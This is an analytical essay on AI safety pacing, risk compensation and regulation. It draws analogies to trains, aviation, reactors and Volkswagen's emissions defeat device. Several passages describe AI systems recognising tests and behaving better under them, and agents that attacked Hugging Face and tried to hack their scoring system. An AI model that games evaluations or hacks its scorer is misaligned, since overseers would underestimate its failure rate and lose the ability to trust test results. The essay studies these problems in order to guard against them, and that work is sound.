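The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants companies to stop. He imagines a car driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see her own hand. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he said 85 would have been more accurate. The stopping-distance formula supports him if the fog is that thick. A driver who can see half a metre and brakes at 6 m/s² can safely drive at √(2 × 6 × 0.5)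 ≈ 2.4 m/s, or about 9 km/h. Amodei's case for continuing depends on researchers being able to see much further than that. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor how it would find out that it couldn't.

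Other critics think governments won't cooperate. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that China called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". A slowdown by one company might still have some effect, since in Gan's model of the AI race, rivals also slowed a little when one company did.

The older cases support Amodei's general argument better than they support his waiting period. British drivers were safer under a speed limit that the police enforced, and airlines gained from better instruments without a matching rise in deaths. But those rules limited how fast a car could go or how low a pilot could descend, while a waiting period limits only how quickly companies reach the next level, not how high that level can be.

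### What carries over from the older cases

Safety already limits the use of AI where mistakes are costly, as it once limited the speed of trains. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance claims. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistics, largely because nobody can anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

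They also point to self-driving cars, which took engineers more than twenty years to improve through practice, while the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but developers could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer.

Where safety concerns limit the use of AI, better safety allows wider use, and developers used it that way when they released Fable 5 and Astra. It is less clear that safety concerns limit the use of software agents. Many programmers had already turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so a new safeguard may benefit them with almost no downside. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to come from deployed systems, but the Hugging Face attack is evidence against this because it began in a developer's own test.

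AI is also like the older technologies in that failures do more harm as performance rises. A car at twice the speed has four times the kinetic energy in a crash. There is no such formula for AI, but Amodei makes the same point about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is guessing about future abilities and has a policy to promote, but his reasoning is sound.

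AI developers also meet every condition that accompanied a large offset on roads and in mines. They know which safeguards they have added, even if they misjudge how well these work. They profit from going further, other people bear much of the harm, and few outsiders enforce a limit. A large offset is therefore plausible in AI, though nobody has measured one.

### A system that recognises the test

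Brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but AI systems may not. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish test transcripts from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had detected that they were being scored, because they tried to hack the system scoring them.

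Recognising a test does no harm if the system behaves the same way afterwards. If it behaves better, the test gives too low a figure. When a system behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and normally in the rest,

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose an old model fails 5% of tasks and never recognises a test, so its developer measures a 5% failure rate. A new model also fails 5% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests and passes those, so the developer measures 1%. The developer concludes that the new model is five times as safe and gives it five times as much work. It expects total harm to stay the same, but harm rises fivefold.

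If an AI system recognises that it is being tested, any resulting error is harder to catch than a faulty reactor meter. Engineers at the Byron nuclear plant found their meter's error because a second set of readings differed from the first. If the system recognises most tests, extra tests can all be wrong in the same direction, like three autopilot channels that share a fault.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI system might learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. In both cases, the remedy is to compare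 test results with behaviour in real use.

### Too few accidents to learn from

Railways, airlines and car makers improved by studying accidents. The second collision at Abbots Ripton prompted the tests that showed how much distance trains needed to stop, and the Grover explosion led to the boiler law. Learning from accidents is a poor method for a technology whose first serious accident could affect everyone.

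Testing can't easily replace that experience. If a system has a chance *q* of causing a disaster each time it runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is about e^(−qn), which falls below 5% once *qn* passes 3. So after *n* runs without a disaster, a developer can be about 95% confident only that *q* is below 3/n. Showing that *q* is below one in ten million, the target British regulators set for fatal accidents in automatic landings, would take 30 million runs without a disaster. OpenAI simulated about 54,000 coding tasks with Astra. Even if none had ended in disaster, the result would show only that *q* was below one in 18,000, assuming the tasks resembled real use. Engineers could calculate the safety of an automatic landing system from the failure rates of its parts, but a language model has no separate parts with known failure rates.

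Amodei hopes developers will learn enough from small incidents to avoid a large one. There have been several such incidents, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. But small failures are a guide only to large ones of the same kind. If a system hid its faults until it became powerful, developers would have no small failures to study.

A developer also has less reason to be careful when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion built a system that did $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. For the operator who earned the same amount from every extra unit, better safety made society worse off whenever she bore less than half of the loss. The company's staff and owners have some reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, since they would die too, but they may still give little weight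 to everyone else's loss.

Chernobyl is the closest of the older cases to AI, because people across Europe bore the risk of a test they knew nothing about. But other countries could keep running reactors of different designs, and they had time to learn from the accident.

### Does anything work like a weather minimum?

A pilot can't lower his own weather minimum, and a power company can't raise its reactor's licensed output. As of early December 2026, the rules and proposals for AI mostly work differently.

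| Limit | What it restricts | Who decides | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | bans a few uses; sets safety requirements for high-risk ones | regulators | in stages |
| California's SB 53 | neither power nor use; large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | state government | yes |
| White House Accord | neither power nor speed; provides for internal controls and outside audits | the companies | voluntary |
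| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | development and release until safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI | company policy |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | company experiment |
| Amodei's proposed law | the same use for 60 to 90 days; release of models that fail safety tests | government agency | no |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | how far AI may surpass people | undecided | no |

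No rule in force sets a maximum for how powerful an AI system may be. The closest equivalents to weather minimums are rules for particular industries. American regulators, for example, decide which medical devices companies may sell, including those that use AI. The US government acted quickly when it put export controls on Fable 5 in June, but it had not published a standard that Anthropic could have checked beforehand to see what would trigger them.

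American AI law may change soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats will take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist them. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI.

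Company thresholds do hold some releases back. OpenAI delayed Astra until it judged its safeguards sufficient, but it had written the threshold, tested the model and judged the result itself. The Great Northern Railway likewise placed its own signals, and it misjudged the distance its trains needed to stop. Written rules can also differ from practice. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

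A cap also needs a unit. Engineers measure a reactor's heat in megawatts and know roughly how it affects the temperature of the fuel. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it can miss what makes a model useful or dangerous. People preferred the small InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, even though the larger model was better at predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't measure which tools a model can use or how long it can work alone.

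OpenAI proposes requiring companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also argues that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing out to careless ones.

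A rule that let AI companies pass a capability threshold whenever they met a fixed safety standard would work much like the licence increases for reactors with better flow meters. Those reactors' higher output used up the whole drop in the chance of exceeding the power assumed in the safety analysis. AI companies would likewise use each safety improvement to build more capable models, and harm would rise if those models did more damage when they failed. Keeping part of the safety gain requires a standard that tightens as capability grows. If a new model could do twice as much damage per failure and people would use it twice as much, its failure rate would have to fall by three-quarters to keep expected harm the same.

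### What the cases would advise

Caps matter most for safeguards that a developer uses to justify doing something riskier. Examples are the classifiers that let Anthropic release Fable 5, the isolated computers that let OpenAI test hacking without its usual protections, and the auto mode that lets coding agents work unattended. A developer can cap the added risk in each case, for example by limiting how many models it tests without protection, or by forbidding unattended agents from deleting records however good the classifier gets. Routine repairs need caps less because they usually don't encourage more risk, just as beams inside car doors gave drivers no reason to speed. But repairs can also become a reason to go further. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws, according to UA.News, and it has made the next training run depend on meeting its security and alignment targets.

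Before a developer uses a safety gain to expand, it should measure the gain under less demanding conditions, as airlines had to do before the FAA let them descend to 100 feet. Suppose a developer has 100 serious incidents a month and expects a new safeguard to cut them to 40. It might then expect only 80 if it doubled its customers. But if it first tries the safeguard with its existing customers, it may find that incidents fall only to 70. Doubling would then produce 140, more than it had at the start.

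The developer also needs a second measurement that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Fort Calhoun's owner gave up a power increase because it could not explain a small discrepancy in its readings. A similar check for AI would compare test results with what monitors find in real use, and a developer would treat an unexplained difference as a reason to wait. The developer should also count misuse attempts and estimate the damage from each successful one, since both can rise even while the blocking rate improves.

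A software company can run an experiment like the Munich taxi study more cheaply. For safeguards that protect mainly the user, such as auto mode, it could switch on a new version for randomly chosen customers and compare how much freedom they and other customers give their agents. It could introduce other safeguards at random times in different places. Randomizing would help because people who chose auto mode may have differed from other users to begin with. But withholding a safeguard against weapons or large cyberattacks for the sake of an experiment would be reckless.

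Outsiders can't calculate an offset from a blocking rate alone. They need a few more figures.

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| A forecast of harm with the safeguard and unchanged use, made before release | gives the expected safety gain |
| Users, sessions and hours of unattended work, before and after | separates risk per use from total harm |
| The tools and permissions that the system has | shows whether the operating level rose |
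| Serious incidents, including those in tests and internal use, counted the same way throughout | gives the actual change in harm |
| The share of dangerous requests that the safeguard misses | lets others check the forecast |

Suppose a developer reports 100 serious incidents in a million sessions and forecasts that a safeguard will cut them by 60%. A year later it reports 75 incidents in 1.5 million sessions. Incidents per session have halved, so the offset (the share of the forecast reduction that didn't happen) is 1 − 50/60, or about 17%. Total incidents have fallen by only a quarter, so the offset in total harm is 1 − 25/60, or about 58%. Both calculations require the forecast, and the session count is needed to tell how much of the lost gain came from extra use.

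Someone independent also has to check the figures. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun to admit them, and OpenAI has promised to. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Even limited access would help if the evaluators could see incident reports and usage records, because companies have the strongest reason to present those figures favourably.
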